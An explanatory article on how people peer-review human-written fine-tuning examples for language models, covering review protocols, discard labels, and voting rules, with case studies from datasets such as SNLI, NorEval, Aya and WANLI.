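# Peer review of human-written training examples for language models

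## What is peer review of training examples?

Peer review of training examples is a form of quality control in which one person checks examples that another person wrote to train a language model. The writer produces an example, usually a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. The reviewer checks it against the project's guidelines, then accepts it, edits it, returns it to the writer or discards it. To discard an example, the reviewer gives it a discard label, which marks it for exclusion from the finished dataset. Developers use such datasets for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned to predict text trains further to imitate the responses in the examples.

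### What the model does with an example

*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) collects errors from three datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. One is Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 tasks that researchers converted from older datasets and peer-reviewed on the code-sharing site GitHub. In one example, the prompt contains a passage explaining that sperm from separate acts of intercourse can fertilise two eggs from the same cycle, so twins may have different biological fathers. A question follows about whether a woman can have twins with different fathers. The response in an early version of the dataset is "No", because the yes and no labels were swapped during the conversion.

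A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the token that the expert actually wrote, as *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) puts it in a plain-language account. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the formal version. For a dataset of N prompts x and responses y, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

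$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Suppose that before training, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 on the twins question and "No" a probability of 0.1. A correct example would add about 0.11 to the loss. The false one adds about 2.3, so it pushes the parameters much harder, and away from an answer the model already had right. The formula doesn't distinguish false responses from true ones. A single bad example among many thousands may have little effect, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that errors in converted datasets often affect a large share of a task's examples, so the model is trained on the same error repeatedly. Some of the errors they catalogued also appeared in the behaviour of trained models.

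Developers often compute the loss on the response alone because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model should learn to answer and doesn't need to learn to predict the user's question. The model therefore learns to cope with spelling mistakes in prompts but learns to make the ones in responses. The annotation guidelines in *DONKII* similarly told annotators to judge by the response, since it is unclear whether a poor prompt with a good response helps or harms training, except when nobody could guess what the prompt meant.

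Careless responses can be harder to spot than false ones. In another of the catalogued examples, a model calculates the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. It correctly adds the numbers to get 34, then divides by 5 and gets 6.4 instead of 6.8. The working looks tidy, so a hurried reader would probably miss the error. *What Broke & Why* adds that a model that copies a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator, and does not learn to judge the work it copies. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, but it explains why so much depends on the people who write and check the examples.

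### Four practices that are easy to confuse with it

Peer review overlaps with several other ways of checking data, and published descriptions often use "validation" for all of them. We can use the twins question to tell them apart.

In blind re-annotation, a second person receives the passage and the question without the recorded answer and does the task again. If that person writes "Yes", the mismatch shows that there is a problem, but not which answer is wrong. A peer reviewer sees the recorded "No" from the start and decides whether to accept it. This usually takes less work, and the reviewer can fix the example immediately. However, the reviewer's judgment is less independent, since reading someone else's answer may influence their own.

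In majority voting, several people answer the same question without having to read each other's work, and the most frequent answer enters the dataset. In adjudication, a third person or a committee looks at conflicting answers and resolves the disagreement. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) uses "adjudication" more broadly, for any method of turning several labels into one, including majority voting. Peer review does not require a disagreement, because the reviewer reads an example that nobody has yet disputed.

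An audit comes later, once the dataset is finished. Someone inspects the dataset or a sample of it, counts the defective examples (those that break the project's guidelines), and divides by the number inspected. If the data has already been reviewed, the result estimates the residual error rate, the share of defective examples still in the dataset. The purpose of an audit is to measure the error rate, though it may also lead to corrections.

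An audit can badly underestimate a dataset's error rate. TACRED is a dataset of labelled relations between people, organisations and other entities. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but another team later checked every item and found a rate of 23.9%. Klie and colleagues cite this case as a reason for larger samples and recommend inspecting at least 500 items. Larger samples do help, but sample size alone cannot explain this gap. A random sample of 300 should land within about three percentage points of the true figure, and this one missed by seventeen. Either the two teams counted different things as errors or the sample was not representative.

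### Why free text needs a reader

A project can check labels mostly by comparing different people's answers. The possible answers form a short list, so the project can count how often two people choose the same one and correct the count for chance.

Free-text responses are hard to check by vote, because good responses to the same prompt can differ in almost every line. One prompt in the *DONKII* collection asks for ten fruits to be sorted into three categories. One writer might sort by colour and another by whether the fruit has a stone, and both responses would be fine. In a vote among five such responses, each may well get one vote. The response in the dataset, which a model wrote, puts bananas, apples, pineapples, plums and cherries in "Category 1" and never names a principle for any of its groups. Comparing it with another response would show only that the two differ, so someone has to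 read it to find the problem. A reader might also notice that the prompt is at fault because it never says what the categories should be, which is how Weber-Genzel and colleagues classified the error.

Klie and colleagues therefore consider agreement statistics and adjudication usually unsuitable for text production, but manual inspection suitable for both writing and labelling. Inspection makes reviewing a written response a labelling task, because two reviewers who would not write the same response can still agree that a given response is acceptable. This judgement is still hard. The expert annotators of *DONKII* sometimes overlooked crucial details and changed their minds in discussion. The team therefore decided cases together, which left it without a reliable measure of agreement.

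The difficulty has a partial solution, which Klie and colleagues call indirect validation. It works when the writer produces text to fit a given label, because a second person can then read the text and try to work out what the label was.

### Where the practice comes from

The best-known early use of that device is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built it with about 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true one. The corpus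 contains 570,152 pairs of sentences, each with the label its writer intended.

For about a tenth of the pairs, 56,951 in all, four other workers each chose their own label. A label became official if it got at least three of the five votes, counting the writer's. The writer's label won in 91.2% of cases, and a different label won in 6.8%. In the remaining 2.0%, no label got three votes. The researchers marked those pairs with a dash and left them out of both training and evaluation, so the dash worked much like a discard label, except that it came from a split vote rather than a reviewer's decision. After finding random guesses in an early batch, Bowman and colleagues deleted them and restricted the checking to about 30 trusted workers.

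This was blind re-annotation followed by a majority vote. Nobody edited the sentences, and a clumsy one would pass as long as its relation to the caption was clear. The check covered all 20,000 pairs set aside for development and testing, but only roughly 37,000 of the 550,152 training pairs, or about 7%. For the rest of the training pairs, only the sentence's writer had confirmed the label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes a successor, MultiNLI, whose creators used the same procedure for their development and test examples. They also labelled one percent of the validation items themselves and offered workers a one-dollar bonus for each label that matched theirs.

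The practice of checking and repairing prose comes from a separate line of work. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) described an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. Their rule of thumb was that about 30% of workers' output on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as they could, such as one who corrected a single character in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, such as one who wrecked a sentence by replacing a word with ten near-synonyms.

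The Find-Fix-Verify method gives each stage to different people. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers first mark passages that could be cut, and a passage goes forward if at least a fifth of them mark it. Five workers then rewrite only that passage. Five new workers vote on the rewrites, and the system bars the rewriters from voting. Separating Find from Fix stops a lazy worker from picking the easiest error and ignoring the rest, and a separate Verify stage stops workers from approving their own edits.

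In the last stage of the shortening trial, voters judged 126 suggested edits, 37 of which were ungrammatical. They caught 19 of these and let 18 through, and they also threw out 15 grammatical edits. In peer review terms, they made 18 missed errors (defects that a reviewer lets through) and 15 false discards (sound items that a reviewer removes), so they were wrong about roughly one edit in four. The results looked better in the proofreading trial, where 28 of 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical, but the voters' choices repaired 29 of the 33 errors that workers had flagged. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that crowd workers are much better at verifying than at writing.

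The two trials set different tasks, though. The proofreading voters picked the best of several corrections, while the shortening voters had to flag each bad edit, which is probably harder and is closer to what a reviewer does when accepting or rejecting a single response. This work was on editing documents, years before anyone fine-tuned chat models, but its division of labour is still useful for comparison. A reviewer who both spots a defect and rewrites the response does the work of Find and Fix together, and there is no Verify step unless somebody else reads the rewrite.

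### How common such checks are

Klie and colleagues made the broadest count, examining 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They took their list from the website Papers With Code and kept papers from the main computational linguistics venues. In 298 of the papers, people had labelled or written the data (161 labelling only, 81 writing only and 56 both). The first author went over the whole set several times, coding every paper for the quality measures it reported.

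| Practice reported | Papers | Share of papers with manual annotation |
|---|---|---|
| A validation step after annotation | 125 | 41% |
| Correction of poor items | 68 | 22% |
| Filtering out items | 46 | 15% |
| An estimated error rate | 54 | 18% |

Validation here covers anything from experts inspecting a subset to a full second round by other workers, so a second person must have read every example in fewer than 41% of the datasets. Among papers that reported an error rate, the median was 6%. These rates usually came from a sample, and the median number of items inspected was 200. Klie and colleagues also graded each paper's overall quality management and rated about 30% subpar, meaning that the paper reported no validation, inspection, agreement or error rate and at most combined several annotations.

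One person did the coding for these figures, and some of the grades are subjective. The figures may understate how common checking is, because a project that checked its data but didn't report it counts as one that did not check. They could also overstate it, because the sample leans towards popular datasets from selective venues. Klie and colleagues regard their own statistics as optimistic. The list of papers dates from November 2022, before most human-written datasets for chat models.

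A narrower survey, *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), found reporting just as incomplete. It reviewed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages, nearly all of them made up of existing posts and comments that annotators had labelled. For 69 of the datasets, about half, the accompanying papers described quality assurance unclearly or not at all. Only ten teams had outside experts validate a subset of the annotations. Settling disagreements by vote was more common, and 48 teams used a simple majority. Nine teams dropped the items on which annotators disagreed, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can remove the ambiguous cases that a model will encounter in use.

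## What does a reviewer do with an example?

*NorEval* (2025), a collection of 24 datasets for testing how well language models handle Norwegian, gives one of the fullest published accounts of a reviewer's job. Two of the datasets consist of prompts and responses that people wrote for the project. One has 197 requests to summarise a text, and the other has 144 requests to rewrite one. The creators modelled both on fine-tuning data, including the "Summarize" and "Rewrite" categories of the data behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. They use both datasets only for testing, so their account shows how review of such data works but not whether review produces better models.

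### From practice to the discard label

The project hired eight native speakers, all university students in fields such as language technology and data science, at about $20 an hour. After a joint seminar, each student wrote two practice examples and received feedback from several researchers. Each then wrote 25 examples alone. For each example, the student picked a passage, ideally of 50 to 250 words, from an openly licensed source such as Wikipedia, then wrote a request someone might make about it and the response they would want from a model. The student could use a comment field to tell the reviewer anything useful.

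The organisers collected the examples and gave each student other students' work to review. The reviewer's sheet has a column each for the prompt, the passage, the response, the writer's comment and a label. For each example, the reviewer considers four questions, paraphrased here:

1. Does the response do what the prompt asks, in the right format, length and style?
2. Does everything in the response follow from the passage, and does the response include the important facts?
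3. Do the prompt, passage or response contain mistakes in grammar, spelling, capitalisation, formatting or style?
4. Does the response mostly copy the passage instead of rephrasing it?

Reviewers themselves correct small faults in any of the three texts. If an example has too many faults and would need significant changes, they type "D" for "discard" in the label column. One of the researchers then checks the example and leaves it out if there is a problem.

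The researcher rechecks examples that a reviewer labels as discards, but the protocol has no such step for examples that a reviewer accepts or edits. The researcher can therefore restore a sound example that was wrongly discarded, but won't see an error that the reviewer missed or one that the reviewer introduced while editing. Rereading everything would have been practical here, since the two finished datasets total about 90,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

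*NorEval* doesn't report how many examples reviewers edited or discarded, or how many reviewers read each one. If all eight students wrote 25 examples for each dataset, they produced 200 summaries and 200 rewrites. The datasets contain 197 summaries and 144 rewrites. If reviewers discarded all the missing examples, they removed 1.5% of the summaries and 28% of the rewrites. The same students presumably wrote both, so discards probably don't explain the whole difference. Some students may not have finished the rewriting task, for example.

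### The four questions at work

Take an invented notice:

> The town pool closes on 3 June for roof repairs. The builders expect to finish in eight weeks. Season-ticket holders may swim free at the school pool during the repairs or claim a refund before 31 May. The café will stay open.

One writer responds to a prompt for a two-sentence summary for season-ticket holders: "The town pool closes on 3 June and reopens eight weeks later. You can swim free at the school pool in the meantime or claim a refund before 31 may."

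The response has two sentences and is addressed to the right people, so it passes the first question. On the second, the reviewer finds that the response states the reopening date as certain, although the notice gives it only as the builders' expectation, and changes "reopens" to "should reopen". The response also leaves out the roof and the café, but a ticket holder doesn't need those details. For the third question, the reviewer capitalizes "May". The response passes the fourth because it condenses and rearranges the notice, even though it reuses some of the words. The reviewer keeps the example in the dataset with these two small edits.

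Another writer responds to the same prompt: "The town pool closes on 3 June for repairs to its roof. The builders expect to finish in eight weeks. Swimming lessons will move to the school pool, and the café will stay open."

This example gets a "D" because a reviewer could fix it only by writing a new summary. The response has three sentences instead of two, and the first two copy the notice word for word. It also mentions swimming lessons, which aren't in the notice, and leaves out the free swimming and the refund, which ticket holders most need to know about. A reviewer who reads only for language mistakes would accept it, because the grammar is perfect.

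Many cases fall between these two, and the printed guidelines don't specify how many faults are too many. In *NorEval*'s own sample, the task is to write a two-sentence summary of a passage about Carl Linnaeus's classification of animals. The response explains how Linnaeus defined animals and divided them into groups, but leaves out the passage's final point, that the system stood unchallenged for more than a century. Even here, reviewers could disagree about whether this is an important omission or good summarising.

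### Reviewers who judge but cannot edit

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project whose reviewers labelled messages but could not edit them. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to conversations with an imagined assistant, writing both the user's messages and most of the assistant's replies. Other volunteers reviewed the messages, seeing each one with the conversation leading up to it. They marked whether it was spam and whether it broke particular rules, for instance by containing hate speech or private information, and rated qualities such as politeness and creativity on five-point scales. Under the guidelines, reviewers were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first when judging replies, research the facts, and skip any reply whose accuracy they couldn't determine.

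These labels had different consequences. If several people marked a message as spam, the system removed it automatically. Messages that seemed to break a rule went to human moderators. The system stored quality ratings with the replies, so a mediocre reply could stay in the dataset with a low score. People who train on the data can then choose their own minimum score.

Reviewers didn't edit messages, possibly because later messages depended on them. Each message could receive several replies, and each reply could receive several more, so changing one message could leave all the replies below it responding to text that was no longer there. Kilcher and colleagues don't give this reason, but they do say that several volunteers checked each opening prompt before anyone replied to it, because dozens of later tasks might depend on it.

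In a sample of 74,781 messages from finished conversations in five languages, volunteers and moderators had removed 3,422, or 4.6%. This overstates how many messages they found unacceptable, because deleting a message also deleted every reply below it.

### Reviewers who rewrite but cannot remove

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes 204,114 examples in 65 languages, which volunteers wrote or edited on a platform run by the research arm of Cohere, an AI company. The team based the work on Find-Fix-Verify. One volunteer writes an example. A second gives it a thumbs up or thumbs down and can then rewrite it, which the project calls re-annotation. Another reviewer compares the two versions and rates the new one from 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"). If the rating is below 5, that reviewer can revise the text again. A separate person therefore checks the edits, which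 doesn't happen in *NorEval*.

The Aya dataset includes every original example, even those that got a thumbs down, plus edited versions that differ from their source by at least five characters. The team measured this difference with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The rule excludes near-duplicates, but also short corrections. The answer to the question about twins with different fathers only needed to change from "No" to "Yes", which takes three character edits, so Aya would include the false original without the correction.

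The dataset also includes longer corrections, but it keeps the original text alongside them. Of the released examples, 43,641 are edited versions of examples that volunteers wrote themselves. Fine-tuning a model on the whole dataset therefore trains it on the first drafts as well as the corrections.

The thumbs served mainly as a measurement. For each source of data, the team calculated an approval ratio:

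$$\text{approval ratio} = \frac{T_+}{T}$$

Here T₊ is the number of thumbs up and T is the total number of votes. The analysis covers 40 datasets with at least 20 votes each. Examples that Aya volunteers wrote from scratch had an average ratio of about 0.81. xP3, a collection researchers made by fitting existing datasets into prompt templates, had the lowest average, about 0.50.

The Aya guidelines specified full sentences of reasonable length, so a correct one-word answer could earn a thumbs down, and the votes don't show that half of xP3 is false. Longer examples tended to get more approval, although the correlation was weak, at 0.27. Roughly one in five votes on the volunteers' own work was negative, and the examples that received those votes are all in the dataset.

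Statistics on editing are equally easy to misread. Responses were on average 25% longer after re-annotation, and 40% longer when the source was another volunteer's example. The guidelines urged people to add detail, so the extra length mostly shows that they followed instructions.

Halfway through the project, the team also began to rank volunteers by a score that rewarded edits:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\ \hat{Q} - 3) \times E + \frac{T_+}{T} \times C$$

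E is the number of examples a volunteer has edited, C is the number they have written, and Q̂ is the average rating that other people gave their edits. The approval ratio now covers only the examples the volunteer wrote. Suppose a volunteer edits 100 examples and writes 200, and 80% of the 200 get a thumbs up. The volunteer earns 160 points for writing. They earn another 100 for editing if the average rating of their edits is 4, but none if it is 3, which means "no noticeable difference".

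The formula discourages pointless edits, but it also favours conspicuous ones. A reviewer might rate an added paragraph higher than a corrected date, even when the date matters more. After the score was introduced, volunteers submitted more work and wrote longer responses. There was no comparison group, so it's hard to say how much of this was due to the score.

### Reviewing text from the web

Reviewers can be stricter when the raw material is free. *WikiIns* (Chen, Li and Wan, 2023) presents a dataset for teaching models to edit sentences on request. It pairs Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit and uses the editor's comment as the instruction. People had written all of this text, but not as training data, and many of the comments made poor instructions. In an earlier dataset of the same kind, the instruction "Reword" accompanies a change that adds several facts about which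 features TikTok blocks for children, which nobody could infer from the instruction.

The reviewers first checked whether the comment matched the actual edit, then whether it held enough information for someone to reproduce the new sentence. If it didn't, they could rewrite the comment, preferably with small changes, or discard the example. Reviewers usually correct the response, but here they left it fixed and corrected the prompt. Twenty people started with 100 trial examples each, and the 13 who completed the training reviewed the rest. The reviewers kept 6,060 of about 20,000 examples, 1,584 of them with rewritten instructions. Discarding about 70% would have been very expensive if the project had paid writers for each example, but Chen and colleagues had 1.17 million to draw on.

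They also tested how useful each kind of intervention was by training T5, a small language model from Google, on 4,060 examples at a time and counting how often its output exactly matched the real edited sentence.

| Training examples | Exact matches on the test set |
|---|---|
| Random, with original comments | 17.4% |
| Selected by reviewers, with original comments | 27.4% |
| Selected by reviewers, with rewritten instructions | 30.8% |

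Selection added ten percentage points and rewriting another 3.4. However, the same reviewers prepared the test set, so some of the gain may come from training on instructions that resemble the test. All three training sets were also the same size, so the comparison doesn't account for the loss of the thousands of examples discarded during selection.

In other projects, software removes most of the candidates and people choose from the rest. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) assembled 45,173 Chinese examples for *COIG-CQIA*, mainly from websites, exams and existing datasets. For the question-and-answer site Zhihu, they started with 10 million answers and kept the 2 million with more than 50 upvotes. A filter for sensitive or potentially harmful keywords left 100,000. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored these from 1 to 10, and about 8,000 scored above 8. Human reviewers chose the best 5,600.

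On these figures, people removed about 30% of what the software had let through. But the paper's overview of the finished dataset lists 8,837 examples from Zhihu, more than GPT-4 supposedly passed on, so it's unclear how much the reviewers removed. Liang and colleagues don't give overall totals for edits or discards. The reviewers had broad instructions. They judged each example's usefulness, professionalism, logic, detail, objectivity and harmlessness, and changed the prompt or response when the two didn't match.

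An audit of 100 finished examples found that 98% of the responses were correct and acceptable. Approval on the other three criteria, including completeness and harmlessness, ranged from 95% to 99%. This is encouraging, but two failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The sample also averages fewer than six examples from each of the 18 sources, too few to show whether one source is much worse than the others.

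### Edit the example or return it?

A reviewer who edits an example can finish it in one visit, even if the writer has left. This matters in volunteer projects such as Aya, whose contributors were active for five days on average, so many examples sent back to their writers would have gone unanswered.

But a writer who never sees the corrections may keep making the same mistake. One Aya contributor submitted 3,684 examples in three languages without understanding what a prompt was. They pasted part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the response, with no instruction to continue it. Feedback on the first ten examples might have changed the rest. *NorEval* and *WikiIns* both include this feedback in people's initial training, so that it can influence all their later work. Reviewers can then make later corrections directly in the text.

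Returning an example also means that two people see the final text, because the reviewer reads the writer's new version.

### What should the reviewer know about the writer?

The reviewing sheet in *NorEval* has no column for the writer's name, although students who had met at a seminar might recognise one another's style. Aya's platform showed reviewers the name of the person who had edited the example, a choice Singh and colleagues don't explain. The ratings affected people's places on a public leaderboard, so reviewers could have gone easy on friends or marked down rivals. None of these projects tested whether hiding names changes reviewers' decisions.

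Writers' names are more useful to the people who run a project than to reviewers. OpenAssistant's moderators had a private list, the "Trollboard", of the users whose messages had received the most complaints. A small team used it to decide whose work to inspect first. Reviewers didn't need this information to judge a single message, so a project can track writers without showing reviewers their names.

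The writer's comments can help or mislead a reviewer. In the pool example, the writer might explain in a comment that they left out the café on purpose, which could prevent a needless edit. But a reviewer could also drop a valid objection because of a comment. The model will never see the comment, so a response that makes sense only with an explanation is probably defective.

### One reviewer or several?

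A second reviewer nearly doubles the reviewing time, because both have to read the whole example. Projects therefore tend to reserve extra reviewers for decisions with large consequences, such as those about opening prompts in OpenAssistant or discards in *NorEval*. With several reviewers, a project also needs a rule for combining their votes.

Sometimes even one reviewer is hard to find. For Zulu and Sindhi, a single Aya volunteer in each language wrote and re-annotated all the examples. The platform offered the same steps as for English, but there was no peer to carry them out. In 12 of the 65 languages, five or fewer people produced all the examples, so they would have had to review one another constantly.

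In a smaller job within the Aya project, Cohere used two paid annotators per item to correct machine translations of 200 test prompts in six languages. One annotator edited the prompt, and a second assessed the edit, discussed it if necessary and proposed a final version. The instructions asked for minimal changes, but annotators edited 84.5% of the French prompts and 86.5% of the Russian ones. The French edits changed the equivalent of about 6 words in every 100, and the Russian edits about 37. A project that reports only how many items its reviewers edited could therefore leave out a sixfold difference in how much they changed.

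This is a company's own description of a review step, but it covers translated test prompts rather than training examples. The human-written data behind commercial assistants is harder to study. Kilcher and colleagues note that human feedback data is expensive and often proprietary, and Singh and colleagues list no size for the fine-tuning data of Meta's Llama 2 in their table of instruction datasets. The protocols described here come from projects that published their data, and several relied on students or volunteers. A company with experienced, full-time reviewers may well work differently.

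## When is an example discarded, and what does discarding cost?

In *NorEval*, a "D" marks an example with more faults than a reviewer can reasonably fix. Elsewhere, reviewers also discard examples because they are offensive, because nobody could answer the prompt, because the project doesn't cover the topic, or because the reviewer doesn't know enough to judge them. Unless the reviewer records the reason, the finished dataset doesn't show why an example is missing.

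*CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually detailed list of reasons for discarding examples. The examples came from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 prompt-response pairs whose first drafts were written by an OpenAI model, not by people. Seventeen professional language experts took about 6,000 of the pairs and set aside 1,088 (18%) before revising the rest.

| Reason for exclusion | Share | Approximate number | Example |
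|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | 41.7% | 454 | A request for a title for an article, with a placeholder instead of the article |
| Beyond the experts' knowledge | 27.7% | 301 | A request for the chords of an E minor scale |
| Safety | 15.9% | 173 | Toxic, sensitive or copyrighted content |
| Too much work | 8.2% | 89 | A request to turn song lyrics into a haiku |
| Needs images, video or audio | 6.5% | 71 | A request to list the products in a photo |

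The second and fourth reasons, which make up 36% of the exclusions, have more to do with the reviewers than with the examples. A music teacher, for instance, could check the E minor answer in a minute. The experts excluded these pairs only from revision, and the team left them in the training data to keep its comparison of models fair. Deleting all 1,088 pairs as bad data would remove about 390 that the experts had merely found too specialised or too laborious.

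The right response depends on the reason. The E minor example needs a different reviewer, and the prompt with the placeholder needs its missing article restored. If many examples are out of scope, the writers' instructions are probably unclear.

Reviewers also discard examples for reasons other than inaccuracy, so the discard rate can overstate the error rate. For *Legal-DC* (2026), a set of test questions about legal documents, reviewers rejected 1,680 of 4,800 candidate questions and answers, or 35%. Of these rejections, 38.7% were trivial questions, such as when a regulation takes effect, 18.5% were ambiguous, and 13.6% nearly repeated other questions. The remaining 29.2%, or about 10% of all candidates, had inaccurate answers.

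It also helps to record where a fault came from. *Capturing Visualization Design Rationale* (2025) describes 362 questions and answers that a model generated from students' writing about charts. Reviewers kept 221, or 61%. They distinguished between faults the model had introduced, faults in the students' text, and items that matched none of the available charts. Better instructions to the model might prevent the faults it introduces but would do little about those in the students' text.

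### How bad must an example be?

Some projects set a number of faults at which reviewers reject an example, instead of leaving the threshold to each reviewer's judgment. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), three reviewers checked each test scenario against eight criteria. They sent a scenario back for revision if it failed one to three criteria, and voted to reject it if it failed four or more or contained a fundamental clinical error. A scenario needed approval from two of the three reviewers, before or after revision, to enter the test set. Of 128 scenarios, 89 passed in the first round, 27 in the second and 11 in the third, so the project discarded only one.

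Counting faults makes decisions more consistent, but it gives a clumsy phrase the same weight as a misleading one. The exception for fundamental errors partly corrects for this. *PlanningBench* (2026) instead sorts model-written planning problems by the kind of repair they need. Reviewers can leave a problem unchanged, make a minor edit, repair missing or incomplete source information, or discard the problem if its faults can't be repaired. In one audited batch, 13.85% of the problems needed their source information repaired, and none got the discard label. If reviewers could only accept or discard, they might have discarded many of the problems that needed this repair.

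Discard rates also depend on what reaches the reviewer. For *Delulu* (2026), a test of whether models detect invented elements in computer code, software first ran every candidate example to confirm that it produced the expected error. Three experienced programmers then reviewed the 1,957 that passed, editing 207 and rejecting six (0.3%). A low discard rate can therefore result from good drafts, a strict filter before review, reviewers who repair examples rather than reject them, or careless reviewing.

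### One vote to remove, two to revise

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, used two reviewers per example and gave them different powers over removal and revision. The dataset is for natural language inference, the task in SNLI and MultiNLI of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, wrote the first drafts instead of people. It received groups of five MultiNLI examples with a similar pattern of reasoning and wrote new ones. From an example about parts with a 5% chance of being free of defects and a 95% chance of having one, it produced a sentence pair about 1% of seats being vacant and 99% occupied.

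GPT-3 generated 372,404 usable drafts. Software removed obvious failures, such as pairs of identical sentences, then kept the half on which an existing model's predictions had varied most during training. Workers on Mechanical Turk reviewed 118,724 of the remaining drafts. Of 300 people who took a qualification test, 69 passed, and 62 contributed to the final dataset.

Two workers saw each example separately. Each could give it a label, make small revisions before labelling it, or discard it. The instructions reserved discarding for examples that were low-quality or offensive and would take a great deal of revision to fix, so the label mixes at least two of the reasons above. The team then combined the two workers' decisions:

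- If either worker discarded the example, it left the dataset.
- If both revised it, the team chose one of the two revisions at random.
- If only one revised it, the original text stayed.
- If both left the text alone but chose different labels, the team picked one of the labels at random.

Peer review removed 10,839 examples and left 107,885, or 90.87%. About 3,800 of the remaining examples (3.54%) have revised text. Workers attempted more revisions, but an edit made by only one worker didn't count.

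The team accepted a revision only when both workers had changed the text, because workers often simplified the examples too much. Their edits brought back patterns from earlier datasets that let a model predict the label without relying on how the sentences relate. If both workers changed the text, it probably did need changing. One vote was enough to discard an example, and the team accepted that a mistaken vote could remove a sound one.

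A false discard in WANLI wasted little more than the 24 cents spent on the example's two reviews, because generating all the drafts cost $677.89, less than a fifth of a cent each. The same rule would be much more expensive for human-written data, because a false discard would also waste the writer's time.

SNLI's creators set aside pairs without a majority label, but Liu and colleagues kept examples on which the workers disagreed. In one, the first sentence was that violent crime had fallen by "almost half", and the second was that it had not dropped by half. One worker thought the second followed from the first, and the other saw a contradiction. Two of the researchers relabelled 80 such disputed examples and agreed with each other on only 49%. They concluded that a third vote would rarely reveal a correct label, and that either reasonable label could still be useful for training.

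A model trained on WANLI did better on all eight outside test sets than one trained on MultiNLI, which is about four times larger. The team couldn't afford to test each stage separately, so it's unclear how much the reviewers contributed to the improvement.

### Sending disagreements to an expert

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, gave the final decision to a third person. Their dataset, CAIL-MC, contains pairs of descriptions of Chinese criminal cases, which they used to train and test models that predict verdicts. In the first description, the facts support a particular charge. In the second, a language model has changed one decisive condition so that the facts no longer support the charge, for example by adding details that make the act self-defence. As in WANLI, people reviewed text that a model had written, although the underlying cases were real.

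Eight master's students in criminal law reviewed 12,564 pairs, with two students judging each pair independently. They could only retain or discard a pair, and wrote a brief reason when they considered it invalid. Their decision stood if they agreed; otherwise, a law professor with 13 years' experience in criminal law read the pair and both students' reasons and decided.

The students disagreed on 1,492 pairs, or 11.9%. The project retained 11,478 pairs and discarded 1,086, a retention rate of 91.36%, which is almost the same as WANLI's. But WANLI's rule would have discarded all 1,492 disputed pairs, along with any that both students rejected. Since the project discarded only 1,086 in total, the professor must have saved at least 406 of the disputed pairs.

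This required 1,492 readings by a senior expert. It also missed pairs that both students had wrongly accepted, because the professor didn't see them. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built from prompts about people's circumstances in different countries, avoided the extra readings by removing any prompt on which the checkers disagreed. Such disagreements were rare in a set of 200 prompts. The same policy would have removed at least 406 more pairs from CAIL-MC than the professor did.

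### The arithmetic of voting rules

An invented example makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a project has 1,000 examples, of which 100 are defective. Each reviewer catches 60% of the defective examples and wrongly discards 5% of the sound ones. Suppose also that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If *k* people review every example and any one of them can remove it, the numbers left are

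$$\text{defective} = 100 \times 0.4^k, \qquad \text{sound} = 900 \times 0.95^k$$

The table includes other rules, with figures rounded to whole examples. In the fifth row, the third reviewer is no more accurate than the first two.

| Rule | Sound examples left | Defective examples left | Total left | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| One reviewer | 855 | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
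| Two reviewers, either can remove | 812 | 16 | 828 | 1.9% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to remove | 898 | 64 | 962 | 6.7% |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 893 | 35 | 929 | 3.8% |
| Three reviewers, any can remove | 772 | 6 | 778 | 0.8% |

Requiring both reviewers to vote for a discard keeps nearly all the sound examples but leaves more defective ones than a single reviewer would. Letting either reviewer discard an example leaves far fewer defective ones, but slightly more than half of the 172 discarded examples are sound. Under this rule, the second reviewer removes 24 more defective examples and 43 more sound ones. A third reviewer with the same power removes about 10 more defective examples and 41 more sound ones, or about four sound examples for each defective one.

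The third reviewer is more useful as a referee. This rule does better than a single reviewer on both measures, and the referee reads only about 134 of the 1,000 examples. A real expert would probably do better than the table shows.

The figures depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers err independently, which is unrealistic because some errors are obvious and others are hard for anyone to see. Suppose every reviewer catches the same 60 defective examples and misses the same 40. Each reviewer still catches 60%, but a second one finds nothing new. If their false discards remain independent, the "either" rule leaves 40 defective examples among the 852 kept, or 4.7%, which is slightly worse than using one reviewer. Reviewers who trained together and follow the same guidelines are especially likely to miss the same defects.

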